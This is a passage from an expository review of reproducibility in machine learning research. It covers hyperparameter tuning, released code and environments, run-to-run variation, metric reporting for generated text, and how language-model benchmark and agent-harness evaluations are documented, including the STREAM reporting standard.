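Tuning hyperparameters on the test set is also common. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists well-known code for image and language models that chooses settings on the same data used to report results. One reason is that some benchmarks keep their test labels secret, so researchers use the validation set both to choose settings and to report results. Lucic and colleagues also chose their best GANs by comparing the output with images from the test set.

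Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks to measure the effect of tuning on the test set. Doing so inflated scores on all five, but usually by less than other sources of variation, such as the choice of split. The ranking hardly changed when they tuned every model on the test set, but comparing a model tuned on test data with one tuned on validation data was unfair to the second.

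Every model in the study got the same 30 trials per run, so the reassuring result about rankings may not hold when a team tunes its own method much more than the others. Fregonara and colleagues don't recommend the practice, but they want researchers who follow it to report it, so that readers can at least compare results obtained the same way.

### Models that are too expensive to tune

Running hundreds of trials of a model with billions of parameters is too expensive, so developers tune small models and extrapolate to the large one. They often use a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of training data. A second team usually can't repeat even the final training run, so it depends on the record of the smaller runs.

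Papers often give an incomplete record of their hyperparameters and how they were chosen. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Forty described how they trained the models, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve, and 19 shared their analysis code. These details can change a study's conclusions. One influential study concluded that data should grow more slowly than model size, while a later one concluded that both should grow at about the same rate. Follow-up work traced the disagreement to differences in how the studies counted parameters and in their learning-rate schedules and other training settings.

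Poorly tuned baselines can make new methods look better than they are. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, with ten alternatives. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimisers could train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Several of those papers had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, and Wen and colleagues found that changing just the learning rate in that recipe could make AdamW twice as fast on a small model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast for models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

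Using the same settings for every method would not have been fair either. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimiser.

Wen and colleagues tuned each optimiser in six settings with models of up to about half a billion parameters, then extrapolated to 1.2 billion. They published the code, the best settings and the logs of their runs. A rival benchmark from the same year ranked some of the optimisers differently, and Wen and colleagues could suggest why because both projects had recorded their settings. The rival benchmark used much smaller batches in its most thorough experiments and lower learning rates in its larger ones.

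Extrapolated settings can be wrong enough to distort a comparison. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested a new form of weight decay for the Muon optimiser. With shared settings, it appeared to make training 1.52 times as efficient, but after Xin tuned both versions, the figure was 1.03. The remaining advantage grew with model size, though the largest model had only 15 million active parameters and the results for the two larger sizes came from single runs.

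Xin then used the best settings at the two smaller sizes to predict those at the third. The predictions were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. Using them raised the error by 0.0014 bits per byte for the ordinary version and 0.0020 for the new one, compared with a real difference of 0.0051 between the two. These increases mostly cancelled out in the comparison because both versions had them. If only one version had used a predicted setting, the comparison would have been off by up to 40%.

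Authors who choose a large model's hyperparameters by extrapolating from smaller models should report the sizes at which they searched, the settings and score of every small run, the equation they used to extrapolate, and any check they made near the final size. They should also state whether they tuned the baseline the same way. Readers can then use the small-run results to refit the curve on an ordinary computer and see how much the predicted settings change.

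## Recording the code, the computing environment and the repeated runs

The tweet team can put all its hyperparameters in one configuration file, but the file is of little use without the program that reads it and the libraries that program calls. Papers that shared code did better in the replication attempts described earlier. However, other people may be unable to run the code in a linked repository, and code that runs can give a different score on another machine.

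### What happened when people ran released code

The best-known study, *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* (Collberg and Proebsting, 2016), covers computer systems research, such as databases and compilers, not machine learning. Collberg and Proebsting looked for the code behind papers from eight conferences and five journals and emailed authors when they couldn't find it. They then tried to build the code into a program that would run, but did not check whether it gave the published results.

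Later papers cite the sample as either 601 or 402 papers, and both numbers come from the original project. The team started with 601. *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research*, the technical report by Collberg, Proebsting and Warren (2015), gives 402 in its abstract as the number whose results relied on code. According to the project's website, the University of Arizona's *Repeatability in Computer Science*, the team excluded papers that had no code behind their results, required special hardware, or shared authors with another paper. The published rates are percentages of the 402.

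| Standard | Share of 402 | Papers (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| The team got the code and built it within 30 minutes | 32.3% | 130 |
| The team built it, however long it took | 48.3% | 194 |
| The team built it, or the authors said it would build with reasonable effort | 54.0% | 217 |

The 402 papers include some whose code the team never obtained, so these rates don't mean that half of all released code is broken. Some failures may also have been due more to the people building the code than to the code itself. Volunteers for Brown University's *Examining "Reproducibility in Computer Science"* rechecked an earlier version of the study. Of the 36 supposedly unbuildable systems they rechecked, 34 did build. The volunteers chose which systems to try, so the others may be less likely to build.

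In a smaller test of language-processing code, Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, picked eight papers with code at random from EMNLP 2021 and got the code from only two to run. Six of the eight came with instructions, a list of required libraries, and scripts for training and evaluation, but four of those six failed. One program crashed after an hour, another needed a file that had disappeared from the web, a third mixed up data on the processor and the graphics card, and a fourth relied on a scoring package that nobody could install any more.

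Arvan and colleagues counted any result at all as a success, and even their two successes were partial. One model in the first paper had a published F1 score of 33.2, but they got 5.8. For the second paper, they could run only one pass through the training data instead of 200, and got 87.7% accuracy rather than 90.5%.

*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent and much more thorough test. Five people, working on separate servers with help from coding agents, reran the main results of 36 papers from ICML 2026. They had to choose any unstated seeds and numbers of runs before looking at a score. Of 1,463 published results, 70.3% were compatible with the reruns. For 12.5%, the code ran but the numbers disagreed. Missing files, library problems or faulty code blocked another 12.7%, and the remaining 4.4% needed too much computing power or access to restricted resources.

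The 70.3% is probably too high for ordinary papers. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 of the conference's spotlight papers that came with code, then dropped 14, six of them because code or other artefacts were unavailable. Their compatibility test was also lenient, though the 12.5% still failed it. The test accepted a published score within about three standard deviations of the average rerun, so if the reruns had a standard deviation of one point, a score three points away would pass.

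Even software engineering researchers have no better record of releasing code that runs. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reran artefacts from ICSE, a leading conference in that field. Of 20 from 2023, ten ran completely, four ran partly and six failed.

*ReproRepo* (2026) collected 7,553 reproducibility problems that users had publicly reported in the code released with 1,149 conference papers. A few popular repositories account for many of these reports, so a repository may have no complaints because nobody has tried it.

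### What a usable release contains

Most of these failures have simple remedies. A full release for the tweet classifier would contain the following.

| Part of the release | What the tweet team puts in it |
|---|---|
| Method code | The program that defines and trains M |
| Experiment scripts | Cleaning, splitting, tuning, the baseline's runs and scoring |
| Environment | The exact version of every library, and a container |
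| Code version | The identifier of the saved state (commit) that produced the published scores |
| Commands | One for each table and figure, plus a test that finishes in minutes |
| Expected output | The score and predicted labels from every run, with its seed |
| Hardware and time | Processor model, memory, number of graphics cards and hours per run |
| Notes | Known differences between the paper and the code, with reasons |

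The commit identifier is included because authors keep changing their code after they submit a paper. Collberg and Proebsting asked authors whether their published code was the version that had produced their results. Of the 177 who answered, 83.1% said it was, 12.4% said it wasn't but they could supply the right version, and 4.5% said it wasn't and they couldn't supply the right version.

If a paper lists its libraries without version numbers, anyone rerunning the code will install whatever versions are current that day. Listing exact versions solves this only while someone still hosts them, so Arvan and colleagues recommend a container, which packages the code with its libraries and system software. Containers work well for getting code to run. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) tested automatically built containers on computational notebooks from biomedical papers, and 71.5% of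 the notebooks with no listed requirements ran to the end. But some notebooks that finished without an error still gave different results from the originals.

Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026), in *From Guidelines to Practice*, watched 47 people each try to run one method from computational social science. The success rate was 72% with the original documentation, 84% with improved documentation, and 90% with improved documentation and a ready-made environment. These differences could be due to chance, since only ten people used the ready-made environment. That group ran into significantly fewer errors caused by the repository, but only 20% of the group could compare their output with a reference, because several methods came without one. A team that releases a ready-made environment should therefore also release the expected output.

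If each table has its own command, the second team doesn't have to work out which script produced which number. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), one command rebuilds four figures and a table from stored records and checks that each matches the manuscript's copy byte for byte. (The repository is due for release with a later version of the paper.) A command like this takes little compute because it needs no model, but it checks only the last step of the pipeline. The tweet team would need another command that starts from the raw tweets and retrains M.

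Reporting the hardware and running time lets a second team judge whether it has the resources to repeat an experiment. *RECLAIM* estimated the computing needs of 100 NeurIPS papers, only 20 of which gave the figure directly.

To measure how much a better release helps, Wang and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Opus 5, turn each raw repository into a package with repaired code, an environment, launch scripts and a guide. The guide records each ambiguity in the paper, how the model resolved it and why. Four AI models then tried to reproduce the 1,029 results that people had already confirmed. Their average success rate rose from 76.4% with the authors' own code to 92.6% with the packages. Removing any one of the four parts lowered the success rate, and removing the code or the environment lowered it most. Because people had already reproduced all of these results, the experiment shows that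 a good package saves effort, but not that it would help with results nobody could reproduce.

Released code also needs to remain available, and the safest place for it, as for datasets, is an archive that gives each version a permanent identifier. Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to implementations, disappeared in mid-2025. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) reports that many links to third-party code were lost as a result.

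### Whether a rerun proves anything

Drummond argues against reruns because a repeat is more convincing the more it differs from the original. Suppose the tweet team's scoring script skips tweets that M finds hard. A rerun would repeat the mistake and produce 91.3% again, while a team that wrote its own script from the paper would probably not make the same mistake.

Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, object to how conferences encourage authors to share code. They argue that reviewers often take attached code as a sign that a paper is reproducible. They accept that code may make reruns easier, but they think it creates new problems for independent reproduction, and they oppose forcing authors to submit it. They concede that the evidence is limited.

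Defenders reply that code shows details the text omits, such as whether the authors applied SMOTE before or after splitting the data. Gundersen and colleagues write in their 2022 review that code describes implementation details perfectly, but this is true only of the code that produced the results. Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that public code sometimes lacks steps that raised the published score, such as averaging the predictions of several models.

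In the 2026 reruns, Wang and colleagues found 183 results for which the authors' code did not return the published numbers, which suggests that rerunning code is worthwhile. A failed rerun is a useful warning, and rerunning code usually takes less work than reimplementing the method. However, a successful rerun is still weak evidence that M is a good method. A second team can get the benefits of both a rerun and a reimplementation by writing its own code first and opening the original only to explain a difference in results.

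Authors have practical objections too. Pineau and colleagues recorded the most frequent ones when NeurIPS introduced its code policy in 2019, along with replies.

| Objection | Reply | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The data are confidential | Add results on a public dataset | Outsiders still can't check the main result |
| A company owns the code | Many industry authors did submit code | Some companies may still be unable to |
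| Few people have enough computing power | Others reproduced AlphaGo and the language model BERT within months | Few papers attract that much effort |

They answered the objection about copied mistakes by saying that checking existing code is much easier than writing it from scratch. NeurIPS did not make code submission mandatory. It expected code only for accepted papers, and only by the deadline for the final version.

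Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest that authors who can't release their code share training logs, the model's raw predictions and the script that computes the score. Outsiders could then recompute the score and see that the training took place, though the files could be forged and wouldn't reveal every kind of leakage.

### Why identical code gives different results

Even with the right code, tweets, settings and seed, the second team may not get exactly 91.3%, because computers round numbers as they add them. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

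A graphics card splits a long sum among thousands of small processors, and the order in which they finish can vary from run to run, which can slightly change the result. Training repeats such sums millions of times, and each update builds on the last, so these small differences can grow. Gundersen and colleagues list other causes of variation. A library may time several versions of an operation and use the fastest, which can change between runs. A program that gives the same result every time on one graphics card can also consistently give a different result on another.

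Many people who work with these programs don't expect such variation. Gundersen and colleagues cite a survey of 900 people in which 84% didn't know or weren't sure that the way an experiment is implemented can cause it.

Programmers can force a fixed order of operations, but this slows the computation. Donglin Zhuang and colleagues found in 2022 that it added up to 746% to the computing time on one type of graphics card and up to 196% on another. They also found that uncontrolled randomness barely changed a model's overall accuracy but had a much larger effect on its results for parts of the data. The tweet team could therefore get two runs that both score 91% overall but differ considerably on a small group of tweets, such as those in a dialect.

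Changing the seed usually affects results more than rounding does. In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning program ten times with the same settings but different seeds. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), although the same algorithm had produced both. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some will give very different averages by chance. A team that runs five seeds of its own method and five of a baseline sees only one division, so it can't tell whether chance produced the difference.

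Large language models can give different answers to the same prompt even when users set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the likeliest next word. In 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server processed requests in batches, and the batch size changed the order in which it added numbers. After the company rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical.

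Researchers who use a commercial model over the internet can't make that repair, and the provider may change or withdraw the model. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review of 29 studies, warns that these problems can prevent a faithful replication even when researchers share their code. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) examined 18 software-engineering articles that used OpenAI's services and had seemed fit for reproduction. Only five were. It partly reproduced the results of two of these and fully reproduced none. Ten of the 18 had not recorded the exact version of the model, and in some cases OpenAI had since retired it.

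A team that relies on such a model should record the model's full version name, the dates of use, the prompts and every setting. It should also save all the raw answers, because they are the only part of the experiment that anyone can still check once the provider retires the model.

### How many runs to report

M's score can vary from run to run, so the tweet team should train it several times with different seeds and report the average and the spread. The smaller the difference the team wants to detect, the more runs it needs.

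Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation, σ, of one point, for both M and the baseline. If the team runs each method n times, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

SE = σ × √(2/n)

The team wants to detect a true gap, δ, of one point. It tests at the 5% level, so the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. To have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold (80% power), the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting δ = 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives

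n = 2 × (2.80 × σ/δ)² = 2 × 2.80² ≈ 15.7

The team therefore needs about 16 runs of each method. (A t-test needs 17, because it has to estimate σ from the same runs.) Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs, so a half-point gap takes about 63 runs of each method.

With three runs of each method, the standard error is √(2/3) = 0.82 points, and the chance of detecting the one-point gap is about 23%. The observed gap would have to be at least 1.96 × 0.82 = 1.6 points to be significant, so a team that found M significantly better would overstate M's true one-point lead by at least 60%.

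Sixteen runs are practical for a tweet classifier but not for a large language model. A team that can manage only three should publish all three scores and avoid claiming small gains. An average with an unexplained "±" is much less useful. If three runs have a standard deviation of one point, the team could correctly write "± 1.0" for the standard deviation, "± 0.6" for the standard error of the average or "± 2.5" for a 95% confidence interval. Readers need to know which of these the paper reports and how many runs were used to calculate it.

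They also need to know what changed between runs. If the team varied only M's starting weights, the error bar leaves out the variation from a different split of the tweets. If the team threw out any runs, it should give the reason for each. For their own reruns, Wang and colleagues sensibly ruled out discarding a valid run just because its score was unexpected.

More runs can't correct a mistake that all of them share. Wang and colleagues write a measured score as

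Y = μ + D + ε

where μ is the average score that the experiment would give if done exactly as specified, D is the shift caused by departing from the specification, and ε is the random variation between runs. Averaging over more seeds shrinks the effect of ε but leaves D as it was. If the second team forgets to remove the neutral tweets, a hundred runs will give it a very precise estimate of the wrong number.

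## Recording how the model was evaluated

Two teams can get identical output from the same model and still publish different scores because they scored the output differently. The team with the tweet classifier can easily prevent this by naming its metric and, for F1, the target class. Any correct program will then compute the same number from the same labels. When a model generates text, whoever programs the scoring has many more decisions to make.

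### Metrics for generated text

BLEU, long the dominant metric for machine translation, compares a system's output with a reference, which is a translation by a person. For each length n from one to four words, the scoring program finds pₙ, the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. It then computes

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is a penalty for output that is shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. The formula doesn't define a word. A program can treat "rich-text" as one word or split it, and can treat "The" and "the" as the same word or not, and these choices affect all four shares.

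In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) measured how the scores of the same translations changed when only the processing of the text before scoring varied. The translations came from one system in a 2017 translation contest and covered 12 language directions, three of which are below.

| Direction | Common tokeniser | Same, with compounds split | Contest's own tokeniser | Contest's own, ignoring case |
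|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 31.2 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 34.2 |
| English to German | 25.8 | 26.1 | 26.6 | 27.2 |
| English to Russian | 33.3 | 33.3 | 32.0 | 32.8 |

The highest and lowest case-sensitive scores differed by 1.8 points for German to English and by about one point on average, which is more than many papers claim as an improvement. A reader can't correct for this by adding a constant, because the contest's own tokeniser gave a higher score than the common one in nine translation directions and a lower score in three.

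Post then tried to find out which settings seven influential papers had used. The answer was unclear for four, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Even the test set can be ambiguous. The 2014 English–German set has two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, and many researchers don't know that both exist.

Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the reference translations, applies a fixed tokeniser and prints a short code for authors to copy into their paper. The code records the treatment of case, the languages, the number of references, the smoothing method, the test set, the tokeniser and the program's version. It takes up less than a line, so even a short paper has room for it.

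ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, has the same problem. Its simplest form, ROUGE-1, counts the single words that the output and the reference share:

ROUGE-1 (F1) = 2 × shared words / (words in output + words in reference)

Suppose the reference is "Passengers complained about delayed trains today" and a model writes "Passengers complain about the delayed train". Both have six words. They share "passengers", "about" and "delayed", so the score is 2 × 3/12 = 50%. If the program first reduces words to their stems, "complain" also matches "complained" and "train" matches "trains", which raises the score to 2 × 5/12 = 83%.

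The effect is smaller over a whole test set but still matters. When *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing about cited papers, replaced one ROUGE package with another, scores rose by about three points, mainly because only one of the packages used stemming by default. Packages can also differ in undocumented ways. In *ROUGE 2.0*, Ganesan (2018) rewrote the metric in another programming language and found that the original software seemed to add 1 to every count of sequences longer than one word. Ganesan left this step out because it isn't in the published formula.

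Authors therefore need to name the package, its version and its settings, but most don't. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) found that authors disclosed which library they had used for only 34.2% of the metrics at INLG, a conference on text generation, and 42.6% at ACL, a larger conference on language processing. Max Grusky's 2023 review of more than two thousand papers that used ROUGE found that most omitted details needed to reproduce the scores, and that many had used packages with faults that produce wrong scores. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) is a good example of fuller reporting. It names its ROUGE library and the one setting it changed, and for a newer metric, BERTScore, it prints a code much like SacreBLEU's.

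Even perplexity, which has a simple formula, comes in several versions:

Perplexity = e^(L/N)

Here L is the model's total loss on a text, and N is the text's length, counted in words or in tokens, the pieces into which a model cuts text. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) computed perplexity both ways from the same losses. Llama-2-7B scored 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, and OPT-6.7B scored 10.86 and 12.29. Llama's perplexity is about half of OPT's per token but 72% of it per word. Llama cuts the same text into more tokens, which makes N larger and makes its per-token score look better.

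### What to record about a language-model benchmark

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions or tasks with a way of scoring the answers. A harness is the program that gives the model the questions and scores its answers. MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, has had several harnesses. Batzner and colleagues cite published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B.

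Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the scoring code. The benchmark's original code compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. A second harness took the letter the model wrote. A third, which produced the 48.8, compared the probabilities of the full text of the four answers. All three are reasonable ways to score the test. Hugging Face identified each program by its exact commit, which is the only safe way to identify a harness that its developers keep changing.

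Suppose the tweet team adds a second baseline by asking a commercial language model to label the 960 tweets in its test set. It could record the evaluation like this:

| What to record | What the team could write |
|---|---|
| Model and access | "Full version name, through the developer's own service, 3–5 March" |
| Prompt wording | "The complete text, with all instructions, is in the repository" |
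| Examples shown | "Five labelled training tweets, always the same five in the same order" |
| Answer extraction | "The first 'positive' or 'negative' in the reply; a reply with neither counts as wrong" |
| Sampling settings | "Temperature 0, at most 200 tokens per reply" |
| Tool access | "None" |
| Attempts allowed | "One per tweet; we resent a request only after a connection error" |
| Grader | "Our script compares the answer with the label in D" |
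| Missing answers | "None after resending" |

The line on answer extraction matters because the extraction method can change the reported accuracy by several points. If the model labels 864 of 960 tweets correctly and 48 of its other replies contain neither label, its accuracy is 864/960 = 90.0% when the script counts those 48 replies as wrong and 864/912 = 94.7% when it drops them.

The number of attempts can matter even more. A model that solves a problem 60% of the time has a 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. Comparing scores from different procedures is misleading for the same reason. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticises a Google blog post for comparing Gemini Ultra's MMLU score from an elaborate prompting method with a GPT-4 score from standard prompting.

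Changing the answer format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the test's creators recommend a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the two models may have tied on the easier version because it had reached its ceiling.

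If another language model does the grading, its version and instructions belong in the record too. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, described joint tests in which language models judged whether AI agents had behaved safely. They disagreed with human graders at an average rate of about 23% for one model and 28% for another. They were usually more lenient than people and also disagreed with each other.

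Harnesses also have bugs. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) describes a widely used harness whose code for BBQ, a test of social bias, assumed a fixed list of "unknown" answers. On a dataset with a different list, it silently misclassified more than 8,000 answers. Naming the harness wouldn't have prevented this, but it lets readers find out later which published scores the bug affected.

Saving every answer helps even more. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's collection of language-model tests, and compared their results with the official ones question by question. On one benchmark, the same recipe selected different questions because a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows. On another, one model's official answers were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. With only the averages,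 they would have seen that the scores differed but not why.

### When the model is an agent

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as searching files, running programs and correcting its own mistakes. The software around the model, called the harness, controls what the model sees at each step, which tools it has, and when it has to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which changing only the harness changed the score. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, a harness made by the model's developer.

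Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. On the same test, the six leading models' scores spanned 4.9 points when all used the standard harness, about half the gap between Opus 4.5's two scores. Adding one search tool reversed the order of two models.

Other studies have found that the harness has a much smaller effect. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models and four harnesses across many benchmarks, and the differences between models were 5.2 times as large as those between harnesses. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, the average effect of each harness was between −0.7 and +0.6 points, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of office work, found an effect of intermediate size. It ran ten models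 with five harnesses each, and a typical model scored 8.6 points higher with its best harness than with its worst.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Harbor's eight models range from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so large differences between them were almost guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues looked at leading models with similar scores and gathered examples where the harness made a large difference, which favours their conclusion. The size of the effect also seems to depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues' general claim that the harness matters more than the model is therefore doubtful, but their case for disclosure doesn't depend on it. Readers most need a benchmark when models are close together, and a few points from the harness can then change the ranking.

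Zhang and colleagues accept a comparison as valid if researchers either run all the models with one fully described harness or run every model with several harnesses and report all the combinations. Using one harness takes fewer runs, but the models may rank differently with another. Testing with several lets readers see how often the ranking changes.

### How often these details are missing

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) report the largest count in *Evaluation Cards*, using a public database of benchmark results from papers, leaderboards and developers' announcements. They checked whether each result came with basic settings such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For agents, they also checked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation's limits. Of 50,461 results, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. The temperature was missing from 93.9%, and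 no result for an agent included the plan or the limits.

Reuel and colleagues also examined 180 cases in which a model's developer and an outside party had both reported the model's result on the same benchmark. On average, the outside parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' contained none.

These figures probably overstate what the original authors left out. The count can include only what reached the database, so a temperature reported in a paper's appendix counts as missing unless someone copied it over. Batzner and colleagues, who built the database, found the temperature in 23% of records when they gave each of its 31 source formats equal weight. That is still low, but it suggests a few large sources with no settings pull the overall figure down. By November 2026, the website for the project, the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, listed 78%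 of 134,652 results as incomplete. The database had almost tripled in size by then and its mix of sources had probably changed, so the drop doesn't mean that reporting improved that quickly.

Even complete records would meet only a low standard, because the basic settings don't include the seed or the hardware. Outside checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Of 181 groups of results that several organisations had reported on the same metric, 94 (52%) contained results that differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. That threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of these differences may be random.

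### Models that change or disappear

A complete record may still not be enough if the model runs on a company's servers. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025), the study that could run only five of 18 sets of released code, also examined how a larger group of 85 software-engineering articles from two 2024 conferences described their experiments. Of these articles, 69 used OpenAI's models.

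| Detail | Articles that gave it (of 85) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | 77 | 91% |
| Prompts, or templates for them | 50 | 59% |
| Temperature | 29 | 34% |
| How the team handled limits on input length | 22 | 26% |
| Other sampling settings (top-p and top-k) | 14 | 16% |

The eight articles without a model name used descriptions such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT", so nobody can replicate their experiments. Another 35 of the 85 shared no code or data, and 15 shared too little to use. Seven of the articles were included because they had earned a badge for their artefacts, so ordinary articles may do slightly worse.

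Angermeir and colleagues ran each of the five working studies up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study. One had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of programs from Python into other languages correctly. In 15 reruns, the average success rate never exceeded 56%. Chance can't explain a gap that large, but the cause is hard to identify because the team had to choose a version of GPT-4, which the original article didn't specify, and rebuild the software that ran the translated programs.

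Using a different version can change a study's conclusion as well as its scores. Another of the five studies proposed a way of prompting a model to summarise code. When Angermeir and colleagues compared the method with its baseline again, on a version of GPT-3.5 that was probably newer, it still did slightly better for Java but worse for Python and PHP. They could not repeat most of the study because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model.

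Researchers can make their scoring repeatable even if a company later withdraws the model they tested. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive writing by 18 models, reports that nobody can regenerate its models' outputs exactly, because it kept no full log of the runs and didn't fix its software versions. But it released the outputs, and running the public scoring program on them reproduces the published automatic scores exactly.

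*SlopBench* also reports which outputs are missing, which few papers do. Only 1.15% are missing overall, but most of those are in a few places. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, lacks 77 of its 270 answers in the workplace-chat category, including every answer for six of the 27 scenarios. The benchmark averages the scores of whatever answers are available, so a model could gain from failing to answer the hardest questions. To check this, *SlopBench* rescored all the models on only the scenarios that every model had completed. The top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same, but seven models in the middle moved. Future runs will log the date of each output, the provider's settings, every failed request and a hash of each output.

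A team that relies on a commercial model can also repeat its main comparison on an open model, whose files others can download and keep. If a new prompting method beats its baseline on both, the finding is less likely to be lost if the company withdraws its model.

### Templates for reporting evaluations

Poor reporting matters more when a developer uses an evaluation to argue that a model is safe to release. Developers publish these results in model reports, also called system cards, which have had no common format. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a six-part standard for reporting benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

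| Part | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger that the test relates to, the results that would rule it in or out, and a sample question |
| Test and scoring | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts and tools |
| Performance | Typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
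| Baseline | How human experts scored and how the developer recruited them, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and how much time staff had to study the results before release |

Each item is graded satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. This improves on the yes-or-no items in most surveys, because a vague sentence about prompting doesn't get full credit. Developers may leave out details that could help an attacker, provided they show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM grades the reporting, not the quality of the test.

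Reed and two colleagues, who had all worked on the STREAM checklist, used it to score three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The checklist has 28 items, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders.

| Report | Best-documented test: items at least partly satisfied |
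|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 items, 16 were at least partly satisfied by one or more reports, so developers could improve a good deal by copying each other. No report even partly satisfied the other seven. No report included a sample question, described the elicitation in full, or stated concretely what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Developers may have kept some of this back for security or commercial reasons. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the scores reflect reporting practice at the time, not a failure to follow the standard. Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published more than most.

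Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added the published scores of human experts on the same six tests. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three and possibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts answered the virology test in a harder format, but without the experts' scores, readers couldn't tell whether the model's abilities were a cause for concern.

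STREAM covers one kind of risk and one kind of test. More recent projects are broader, and some try to spare authors from filling in another form. Batzner and colleagues offer a standard file format for results from any source. It has fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model, the settings, the metric and, optionally, each answer. Programs convert the logs of three common harnesses into this format, and the database accepts incomplete records so that older results aren't lost.

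*Evaluation Cards* builds on that database. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice to decide what a reader needs. Their software fills in as much of this as it can from existing records and shows what is missing. They argue that forms that authors must fill in by hand duplicate work and have rarely caught on. The criticism is fair, but software can't recover a setting that nobody saved. The typical benchmark in their collection had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

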